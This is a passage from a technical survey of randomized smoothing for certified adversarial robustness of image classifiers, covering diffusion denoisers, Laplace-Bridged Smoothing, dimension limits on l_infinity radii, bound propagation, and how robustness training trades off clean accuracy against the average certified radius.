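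### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are much stronger denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), by Carlini and colleagues, combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier. If the denoised image is nearly always close to the original, the combination should be about as accurate on noisy images as the classifier is on clean ones. Better ordinary image classifiers can therefore lead to larger certified radii.

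A diffusion model expects its input in a particular form. At step t of the noising process, the image is

√a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε. Multiplying this by √a_t gives the right form if a_t = 1/(1 + σ²), so the developer looks up the step with that value and runs the model there. At σ = 0.5, for example, a_t is 0.8 if smoothing and the model use the same pixel scale. One diffusion model therefore covers many noise levels, whereas Salman and colleagues needed a new denoiser for each.

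*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) attributes the method's scalability to the availability of both its parts, since large pretrained classifiers are now easier to obtain than classifiers specialized for Gaussian noise. In late 2025, Sun and colleagues still used diffusion denoisers for their certified choice of noise level. Their ImageNet system certified 60.6% of images at l_2 radius 0.5, compared with 33% for the earlier denoisers, but the classifiers also differed. On audio, the approach gave higher certified accuracy than noise augmentation in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), except at small l_2 radii with σ = 0.5.

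### Denoisers for other noise

A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise can be used directly for l_infinity, because Gaussian noise is a good choice for that norm. The 56% certified accuracy at l_2 radius 0.25 in the table also holds at l_infinity radius 1.15/255. The l_2 certificate also holds for l_1 at the same radius, but the best l_1 results come from uniform or splitting noise.

Using a Gaussian denoiser with uniform noise leaves the certificate valid but is likely to lower p_A. A denoiser trained on squared error learns the expected original image given the noisy one, and this expectation depends on the noise distribution. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and σ = 1. The table gives the expected original value for three noisy values.

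| Noisy value | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1 |

Under uniform noise, a value of 1.5 carries no information about the original, while a value of 1.8 is possible only if the original was 1. A Gaussian denoiser treats the two values almost alike. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' experiment on mismatched noise, in which every classifier they tested was most accurate on the noise it had trained with.

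A diffusion model has the same limitation at every step, because its training noise is always Gaussian. The developer can choose a step where the noise has the same variance as the uniform noise, but its distribution will still be Gaussian. Training a new denoiser on uniform noise is straightforward with either of Salman and colleagues' losses, but it gives up the advantage of reusing an existing model.

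Levine and Feizi trained such denoisers to test whether denoising could close the gap between additive uniform noise and splitting noise. Using the code and default settings of Salman and colleagues on CIFAR-10, they tested three arrangements: a denoiser trained through the frozen classifier, a denoiser trained on squared error, and the squared-error denoiser with a new classifier trained on noisy images passed through it. At σ = 2 and above, splitting noise still performed clearly better in all three. Additive noise appeared to do better at large radii in one case, but that classifier's clean accuracy was about 10%, no better than always predicting the same class.

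Levine and Feizi suggest that additive uniform noise may also be harder for the denoiser to learn. They tested small denoisers, so a much larger one might succeed. But closing this gap requires no training, because the fixed function that converts additive uniform noise into splitting noise with independent thresholds can serve as the first layer of the base classifier. The certificate remains valid.

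### Knowledge transfer from a robust network

A developer who already has a robust base classifier can use it to train another with less computation. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, call the existing network the teacher and the new one the student. At each training step, both networks receive the same noisy copy of an image. The loss is the Euclidean distance between their class probabilities and does not use the labels. Training updates only the student's weights.

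Training the student to match the teacher's average probability for the true class on noisy copies of an input makes the student as reliable as the teacher on those copies, regardless of how the teacher was trained.

Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with SmoothMix and used it to teach three newer architectures. The table compares the students with networks of the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix, all on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. The teacher had an ACR of 0.550 and a clean accuracy of 76.9%.

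| Architecture | ACR: SmoothMix | ACR: transfer | Clean: SmoothMix | Clean: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 0.516 | 0.558 | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| DLA | 0.551 | 0.554 | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| RegNetX | 0.538 | 0.564 | 76.5% | 77.9% |

All three students had a higher ACR than both the teacher and the directly trained networks, and transfer was eight times faster on average. A student can also become the teacher of the next network. If no teacher exists, Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest training a small, fast architecture first, which adds time only to the first transfer.

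Like noise augmentation, transfer should also work with uniform or splitting noise. With the deterministic version of splitting noise, the teacher and student would need the same pixel offsets. But transfer could save less computation in l_1. SmoothMix takes about 12 passes per image on CIFAR-10, while the best l_1 networks use noise augmentation or stability training, which take one or two. Transfer also has to run the teacher on every noisy copy. It would be useful for l_1 mainly if students outperformed their teachers there as well.

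### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose to do without noise training altogether. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), takes an ordinary network and calculates approximately how noise would affect its output. The name refers to a mathematical approximation and has nothing to do with Laplace noise. For one image, LBS works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Record the features, which are the values that enter the last layer, and the class scores.
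2. Compute the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel value. Treat the features as linear functions of the pixels with these slopes.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of the class scores under the noise, and treat their distribution as Gaussian. The covariance includes a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
4. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. The Laplace bridge is the formula for this conversion.
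5. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the count and insert it into the radius formula as p_A.

Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

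Lin and colleagues report much higher l_1 accuracies on CIFAR-10 for LBS than for counting votes under uniform noise, as the table shows.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes, uniform noise, no noise training | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Counting votes, uniform noise, noise augmentation | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| LBS, Laplace noise, no noise training | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
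| LBS, uniform noise, no noise training | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

### What the LBS guarantee covers

The linear approximation in step 2 assumes that the noise is small. For l_1 radius 3 with uniform noise, σ must be at least 1.73, which gives noise vectors a typical length of 96 on CIFAR-10, where two images can be at most 55 apart. Nothing suggests that a deep network is close to linear over such distances.

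Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of step 4 that holds when the covariance of the class scores is small. The bound contains an unspecified constant, and the method does not subtract the error from p_A. The theorem takes the Gaussian from step 3 as given, so it does not limit the error of the linear approximation. The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 5 applies to p_A for the Dirichlet distribution, not for the network.

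The l_1 results have another weakness because the theory assumes Gaussian noise. Lin and colleagues present the results for other norms as an illustration. Step 3 uses only the noise covariance, so the method assigns the same p_A to Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at equal σ. But Yang and colleagues found large differences between these noise types in real networks.

Lin and colleagues' own comparison in l_2 shows that the approximation fails. At σ = 0.5, counting the votes of CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, while LBS gave 85.4%. An image counts toward either figure only if the lower bound on p_A is above one half, and with 100,000 votes the sampling error is tiny. So for about 77% of the test images, LBS puts p_A above one half where direct counting does not. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy was 0.4% with direct counting and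 67.0% with LBS.

Noise augmentation greatly raises the true p_A and increases certified accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% when measured by vote counting, but certified accuracy under LBS falls slightly. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training brings the class scores closer together, which makes their approximation less accurate and more conservative. Whatever the reason, certified accuracy under LBS cannot guide the training of base classifiers, because it can fall when p_A rises.

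The certificate therefore covers, at best, a smoothed version of the linear model that LBS builds around one image, not the original network under smoothing. An attacked image would get a different linear model, and the radius formula doesn't apply to a base classifier that changes with the input. Per-image noise has the same problem. The LBS figures are not comparable with valid certificates in any norm.

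### Proxy certificates

An approximation that takes little compute can still support a guarantee if the developer measures how often it is wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does this with a proxy certificate, a simple rule for accepting or rejecting each prediction. For example, a prediction might be accepted if the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold.

The developer sets the threshold using unlabelled calibration images from the same source as the future clean inputs. This guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share α of future inputs will have a prediction that an attack has changed but the rule has approved. The guarantee doesn't hold for each image or class separately, and the rate may exceed α for a particular calibration set.

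Smoothing extends the guarantee from clean to attacked inputs. Suppose α is 5%, σ is 0.5 and attacks have an l_2 norm of up to 0.14. By the Gaussian formula, such an attack can raise an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, to at most 5%. In the variant that needs the least compute, which uses one noisy copy per calibration image, the threshold must therefore keep the error rate below 2.7%. Other noise distributions need their own formula.

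With these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions, using 1,950 network runs per image for the certificate. The proxy accepted 56.1% with a single run. A combined version, which falls back on ordinary smoothing whenever the proxy rejects a prediction, accepted 72.4% with 779 runs on average. These percentages include wrong predictions, and all three methods need another 50 runs to choose the class.

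Proxy certificates reduce the computation needed for certification but do not enlarge the radii, so they still need a base classifier that is reliable under noise. LBS could be used soundly within a proxy certificate if a developer took its estimate of p_A as the approval rule and calibrated the threshold against vote counts. For a network trained without noise, the threshold would then have to reject almost every image.

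## Why radii shrink for norms above l_2

Training can raise p_A, but it cannot change the formula that turns p_A into a radius. For Gaussian noise and p above 2, this formula contains the factor d^(1/p − 1/2), which falls as the number of coordinates d grows. Research from 2020 shows that other noise distributions cannot avoid this decline if the certificate uses only p_A. Certificates that use more information can avoid it in theory, but their measured gains have been small so far.

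### The size of the loss

Converting a Gaussian l_2 radius to l_infinity divides it by √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet image with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The table gives the radii at σ = 0.5.

| p_A | l_2 radius | l_infinity radius, CIFAR-10 | l_infinity radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 | 0.42/255 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |
| 0.99993 (all of 100,000 votes) | 1.91 | 8.8/255 | 1.25/255 |

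Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 requires removing nine tenths of the wrong votes, but on ImageNet it adds only a third of a brightness step to the l_infinity radius. Even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of little more than one step.

More noise would also enlarge the radius. With p_A = 0.9, an l_infinity radius of 8/255 requires σ = 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 9.5 on ImageNet, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The radius shrinks less for norms between l_2 and l_infinity. On ImageNet, the l_3 radius is 14% of the l_2 radius, and the l_4 radius is 5% of it.

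### The limit for independent noise

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* proves a limit for noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric, continuous distribution. A valid certificate must hold for every base classifier with the given p_A, so one bad example is enough to limit the radius. With two classes and x at the origin, the argument runs as follows:

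1. Take a base classifier that adds up all d values of the noisy input and returns class A if the sum is below a threshold.
2. The sum of the noise has a standard deviation of σ√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, the threshold that gives class A a share p_A is at most σ√d / √(2(1 − p_A)).
3. An attacker who raises every value by a small amount a raises the sum by d × a. Class A loses its majority once this exceeds the threshold, which happens when a is at most σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).
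4. The l_p norm of this attack is a × d^(1/p), so no l_p radius can exceed σ × d^(1/p − 1/2) / √(2(1 − p_A)).

At p_A = 0.9, this limit is 1.7 times the Gaussian radius, and at p_A = 0.99 it is 3.0 times. Both ratios are the same in every dimension, so a better noise shape could increase the radius by at most a constant factor. In practice the possible increase is smaller, because a sum of thousands of independent draws is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution.

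A different noise shape could still help if networks reached a higher p_A with it. Kumar and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with several noise shapes and found that p_A depended almost entirely on σ. Yang and colleagues also tested higher noise levels and found an advantage for uniform noise, but its l_infinity radius falls even faster with dimension, as 1/d.

### The limit for any smoothing noise

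Yang and colleagues prove a more general limit, which also covers noise that depends on the input. They first define what makes smoothing useful, since infinitely wide noise would be perfectly robust but would give every input the same prediction. Their definition has two conditions:

- Robustness: if a base classifier gives a class a share of at least 1/2 + s at x, that class keeps at least half of the votes at every input within distance r.
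- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least m between them.

If s is a small enough fraction of m, r can be at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2. For p up to 2, r can be at most a constant, so l_1 and l_2 radii cannot grow with the dimension. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate for every p from 1 to infinity.

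The proof compares distances between inputs with distances between their noise clouds:

1. Measure the distance between two clouds by the largest difference in share that any region can have. This is the total variation distance.
2. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have similar clouds, while accuracy requires distant inputs to have different ones. Smoothing must therefore roughly preserve distances.
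3. Now combine d steps, each of which changes a different coordinate by 1 in a random direction. The l_p norm of the result is d^(1/p), which is only 1 for l_infinity.
4. In the geometry of total variation, d steps of equal size combine to an average length of at least a constant times √d.
5. The two geometries therefore disagree by a factor of √d / d^(1/p), or d^(1/2 − 1/p). No assignment of clouds to inputs can avoid distorting some distances this much, and the robust radius shrinks accordingly.

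Step 4 uses a property of normed spaces called cotype, which describes how fast random sums must grow.

### What the limit assumes

If a certificate uses only p_A, its robustness condition has to cover every base classifier with that vote share, including ones that training would never produce. The theorem also considers two classes, so it applies to most current certificates, which compare the top class with a single rival. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a method that uses all the classes together could do better.

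They call the accuracy condition very mild because the base classifier that separates two inputs can be arbitrary. If no such classifier exists, no statistical test can tell the two inputs apart after smoothing. For l_infinity, however, the condition is stricter than it appears. Two images are at distance 1 if a single pixel value changes from 0 to 1, and an image classifier doesn't have to detect that change.

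The distinction matters when the noise is large. At σ = 9.5, the best possible test for a full change in one pixel value has vote shares that differ by only 4 percentage points. For a brightness increase of 0.1 across a whole ImageNet image, the best test's vote shares differ by 96 points. Noise can violate the accuracy condition and still leave large-scale features visible.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a related limit without an accuracy condition. If noise guarantees an l_p radius r for every base classifier, its variance must be at least of order

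d^(1 − 2/p) × r² × (1 − Δ)/Δ²

in 99% of the coordinates, where Δ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes. For l_infinity, σ must therefore grow as √d to keep the radius constant. This limits the noise and not the accuracy, so it leaves open whether a network could learn to classify such noisy images.

High-resolution images tolerate more noise if the extra pixels are redundant. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so an image with four times as many pixels can tolerate twice the σ. If p_A stayed the same, the l_infinity radius would not shrink. Kumar and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. At σ = 0.12, p_A rose enough with resolution for the certified radii to grow even for p above 2.

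The effect almost disappeared in the comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The median l_2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so radii for higher norms fell nearly as fast as the formula predicts. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and telling them apart requires some of the detail that the extra pixels provide.

Later work has not found better noise for l_infinity. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes converted Gaussian l_2 certificates as the state of the art among smoothing methods.

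### Gradient information

A certificate can use the gradient of the vote share p_A as well as its value. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) looks for the worst base classifier that matches both. Under Gaussian noise, knowing all the higher derivatives as well would determine p_A at every other input. The limits for certificates based on the value of p_A alone therefore cannot apply to this approach.

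How much the gradient helps depends on the base classifier. The half-space that limits the ordinary radius has the largest gradient possible for its p_A. A smaller measured gradient rules out this half-space, so the l_2 radius grows. At p_A = 0.9, the radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ when the gradient is zero. This gain does not depend on d and does not solve the l_infinity problem.

If the gradient is as large as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space with a known direction. Its l_infinity radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) divided by the l_1 norm of the unit vector in that direction. This norm is √d if all pixels matter equally and 1 if only one pixel matters. Knowing the gradient can therefore remove the dimension factor for a base classifier that relies on a few pixels, but image classifiers usually use many.

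Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that the full vector would take about 10 billion noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion per ImageNet image. The l_1 and l_2 certificates need only summary measures that take far fewer samples to estimate. The l_infinity certificate needs the gradient's l_1 norm, and the number of samples required to estimate it still grows in proportion to d.

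They tested their method on the networks of Cohen and colleagues without retraining them. With 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image, l_1 radii grew considerably but stayed below those for uniform noise, while l_2 radii hardly changed. The l_infinity radii improved slightly, but only with 4 million samples.

### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also measures the vote share under a second noise distribution and finds the worst base classifier that matches both shares. The second distribution can contain only the shorter noise vectors. If the base classifier is right on nearly all of them, it cannot be the half-space classifier that is the worst case when only the first share is known. At p_A = 0.9, the boundary of that half-space is only 1.28σ from the image, while typical noise vectors have length σ√d, so the half-space classifier would misclassify many of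 the shorter vectors.

The theory requires two things:

- A concentration condition: the base classifier makes no mistakes on Gaussian noise vectors shorter than some length T, where a fixed share of all noise vectors, such as half, is shorter than T.
- A smoothing noise with widely varying lengths: its density is proportional to ‖z‖^(−2k) × exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ'²)), where z is the noise vector, k is slightly below d/2, and σ' keeps the noise level at σ.

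If d is large enough, the certified l_2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. This gives an l_infinity radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. At σ = 0.5, it is 2.6/255, six times the Gaussian radius for ImageNet at p_A = 0.9 but less than the Gaussian radius for CIFAR-10. Without the special noise, no certification method can guarantee an l_2 radius that grows as √d, even if the concentration condition holds.

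A finite sample cannot show that a network never makes mistakes. Even if all votes agree, the lower bound on the second vote share stays below 1, and this small uncertainty quickly suppresses the growth with d. More samples reduce the problem but do not remove it.

The researchers trained networks using noise augmentation, consistency regularization and SmoothMix with their usual losses, changing only the training noise, which they drew from the new distribution. For certification, they divided the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions. The table compares this with using all the samples to estimate p_A, for the same networks and smoothing noise. All radii are l_2.

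| Dataset and training | Radius 1: p_A only | Radius 1: both shares | Radius 2: p_A only | Radius 2: both shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | 18.9% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 32.3% | 35.2% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothMix | 34.2% | 35.9% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet, noise augmentation | 33.2% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 36.8% | 39.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
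| ImageNet, SmoothMix | 24.6% | 26.8% | 10.1% | 12.1% |

The gains range from 1.5 to 5 percentage points. They carry over to l_infinity because the noise is spherically symmetric. However, an l_2 radius of 2 on ImageNet corresponds to an l_infinity radius of only 1.3/255. Ordinary Gaussian noise with a strong training method and the usual certificate does as well or slightly better.

The training methods may be limiting the gains from double sampling. On an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, the second vote share roughly doubled the radius. Training on the new noise raised certified accuracy, but more for the ordinary certificate than for double sampling. A loss designed for double sampling might put extra weight on mistakes under short noise vectors, since the concentration condition concerns exactly those. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* leaves developing such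 a loss to future work.

### Restricting the inputs

The relevant d is the number of coordinates an attacker can change, which in images usually includes every pixel. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the features of network traffic that an attacker controls. There are about 14 to 27 of these, so the conversion divides the l_2 radius by only 4 to 5. But certifying against an l_infinity attack of size 0.05 still requires an l_2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26, more than the radii of 0.05 and 0.15 used in the evaluation.

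Another idea is to discard noisy copies that could not be real inputs and count votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual l_2 formula remains valid if the set of permitted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The formula can fail for other sets because the share of copies kept changes when the attacker moves the input.

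In a one-dimensional example, a filter keeps only copies on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. At one input, the leading class receives 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total is safe and gives a radius of exactly 0.10 here.

The permitted range of pixel values is a convex set, but discarding every noisy image that falls outside it is impractical. At σ = 0.5, a mid-grey pixel value stays between 0 and 1 with a probability of 68%, so all 3,072 values of a grey CIFAR-10 image stay in range with a probability of about 10^(−509). A developer could instead draw the noise for each value so that the result stays within the permitted range. This might raise p_A, but the conversion to l_infinity would still divide the radius by √d.

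Filtering has not enlarged radii in practice. Khilji and colleagues tested a non-convex filter at σ = 0.25 on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10. At l_2 radius 0.2, their best valid certificate covered 892 images, while ordinary smoothing covered 948. For a published confidence filter on CIFAR-10, the invalid formula gave a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5. Only 32% was provable, compared with 39% without a filter. They also confirmed that predictions changed inside the supposedly certified radius for 12 of 128 selected images.

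### Networks trained by bound propagation

Bound propagation certifies a network using its weights instead of its votes. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest version, starts with the range of each pixel value under an l_infinity attack and calculates each unit's range layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The prediction is safe if the true class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score.

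IBP avoids the dimension limit because its certificate uses the whole network and not just p_A. Intervals also describe an l_infinity ball exactly, because the ball is a box. A large number of inputs still causes difficulty, because a unit's range widens in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Training must keep these sums small, which restricts what the network can learn. The ranges are also too wide because IBP ignores dependencies between units' values. If two units always have the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP allows their difference to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always 0.

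Recent methods therefore combine IBP with adversarial training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduce AD-CERT, which uses the loss

The training loss is (1 − w) × KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on an attacked image) + w × (cross-entropy for the worst scores that IBP allows).

The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It resists attacks well but is very hard to certify. The first term transfers the teacher's behaviour to the student, and the second makes the student certifiable. After training, an exact verifier checks each image, dividing difficult cases into smaller ones.

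The table gives certified accuracy at three l_infinity radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. CC-DIST also learns from a robust teacher but copies the teacher's internal features. SortNet uses an architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
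| IBP alone | 56.0% (67.5%) | 35.3% (48.5%) | 19.8% (26.8%) |
| SortNet | 56.9% (67.7%) | 40.4% (54.8%) | 18.2% (25.7%) |
| CC-DIST | 64.6% (81.6%) | 35.5% (55.1%) | 27.9% (43.8%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.1% (79.2%) | 35.8% (53.7%) | 28.2% (40.1%) |

Smoothing is still competitive at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv reaches 68.2%, higher than any figure in that column, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%, although some of the networks behind this result used extra data.

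Bound propagation does far better than smoothing at 8/255, which corresponds to an l_2 radius of 1.74. The highest certified accuracy in the double-sampling experiments at l_2 radius 1.75 was 18.7%, about half of AD-CERT's 35.8%. Clean accuracy was also lower with smoothing, at 47% for Cohen and colleagues' network at σ = 1, compared with 53.7% for AD-CERT.

AD-CERT's certificates also have no sampling error, but obtaining them lowers clean accuracy and limits the size of the network. The student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. Melis and colleagues use a seven-layer convolutional network, and their largest dataset is TinyImageNet. Smoothing works with much larger networks on full ImageNet, where SmoothAdv certified 38.2% of images at 1/255 with a clean accuracy of 54.6%.

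## What larger radii cost in clean accuracy

Enlarging certified radii can lower clean accuracy in two ways. More noise hides more of the image, which makes any network less accurate. At a fixed noise level, training objectives that enlarge radii usually also lower clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 for six existing training methods, using Gaussian noise, l_2 radii and a single network architecture.

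### The cost of more noise

With noise augmentation, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% at σ = 0.25 to 68.7% at σ = 0.5 and 51.5% at σ = 1. Súkeník and colleagues examined the same decline in Cohen and colleagues' networks, counting wrong answers separately from abstentions.

| Noise level σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
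| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Abstentions account for about three quarters of the accuracy lost between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1. Wider noise spreads samples across the regions of more classes, so p_A often falls below one half and the classifier must abstain under the short radius formula. Using the full formula, with p_B, would remove most abstentions, although some of the new answers would be wrong.

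More noise still enlarges the radii of the images the classifier gets right. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) found in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that the mean radius of these images rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But the ACR peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

### The cost of a robustness objective

The next table compares training methods at σ = 1, using figures from Sun and colleagues. The last column gives the radius at which each method overtakes noise augmentation, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured radii.

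| Training at σ = 1 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | Overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | – |
| Consistency regularization | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% | 0.48 |
| CAT-RS | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 0.46 |
| SmoothMix | 42.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% | 0.49 |
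| MACER | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% | 0.61 |

Every objective lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points and roughly triples certified accuracy at radius 2. With less noise, the objectives overtake plain noise augmentation at smaller radii, between 0.24 and 0.35 at σ = 0.5 and between 0.15 and 0.28 at σ = 0.25. A developer who needs only a very small radius at a given noise level is therefore better off with plain noise augmentation.

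The comparison changes if the developer can also choose the noise level. The next table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius across the three noise levels, along with the clean accuracy of the network that achieved it.

| l_2 radius | Noise augmentation: certified | clean | σ | CAT-RS: certified | clean | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 81.3% | 0.25 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 0.25 |
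| 0.5 | 50.0% | 81.3% | 0.25 | 58.8% | 76.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 68.7% | 0.5 | 48.2% | 76.3% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 51.5% | 1 | 38.5% | 62.3% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 51.5% | 1 | 27.1% | 62.3% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 51.5% | 1 | 19.3% | 43.2% | 1 |

At radii 0.75 and 1.5, CAT-RS has higher certified and clean accuracy than noise augmentation because it reaches these radii with half the noise. The two losses in clean accuracy therefore partly offset each other, as they did for stability training at the largest l_1 radii. Radius 1 is less clear, since noise augmentation at σ = 0.5 has 23.7% certified accuracy there and 68.7% clean accuracy.

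### Easy and hard images

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy at small radii to training that shifts effort from hard images to easy ones. In their plots of the distribution of p_A for the true class over the test set, the other objectives leave more images with p_A near 1 than noise augmentation does, but also more with p_A near 0. The same happens on ImageNet. The distributions do not show how p_A changed for individual images.

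Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image affects the network's weights. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, they computed the average length of the loss gradient for easy images (p_A above one half) and hard ones (p_A below one half).

| Training | Easy images | Hard images | Ratio | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Consistency regularization | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
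| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

With noise augmentation, hard images produce gradients more than twice as large as easy ones, because their loss is higher. CAT-RS reverses this. The ratio between the two gradient sizes does not predict the ACR exactly, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularization but a lower ACR. The gradients also come from fully trained networks, so they describe only the end of training.

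### How the ACR hides the loss

This shift raises the ACR because the Gaussian radius grows very steeply near p_A = 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing, so raising its p_A has no effect unless it passes one half.

Sun and colleagues prove that even a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. A classifier that always predicts the most common of K classes is right on at least 1/K of the images. Its p_A is 1 everywhere, so its certified radius is always the largest that the number of noise samples allows. The ACR is at least 1/K of this maximum, which grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

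On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.95 at σ = 2.5 with the usual 100,000 samples, although its accuracy is 10%. The best ACR of any network in the study is 0.844. The constant classifier's ACR grows with σ because noise never changes its prediction. Taking more samples has much less effect. At σ = 1, its ACR is 0.38 with 100,000 samples, and matching 0.844 would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per image.

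The number of samples can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a test set contains two equally common classes and σ is 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every image. The first three rows below come from Sun and colleagues, and the last applies the same formulas to the usual sample size.

| Samples per image | ACR: constant answer | ACR: p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
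|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The first classifier has the higher ACR in three of the four rows, even though it misclassifies half of the images and the second classifies them all correctly.

### Training for easy images

If the ACR mainly rewards easy images, a method that openly neglects hard ones should do well on it. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to noise augmentation:

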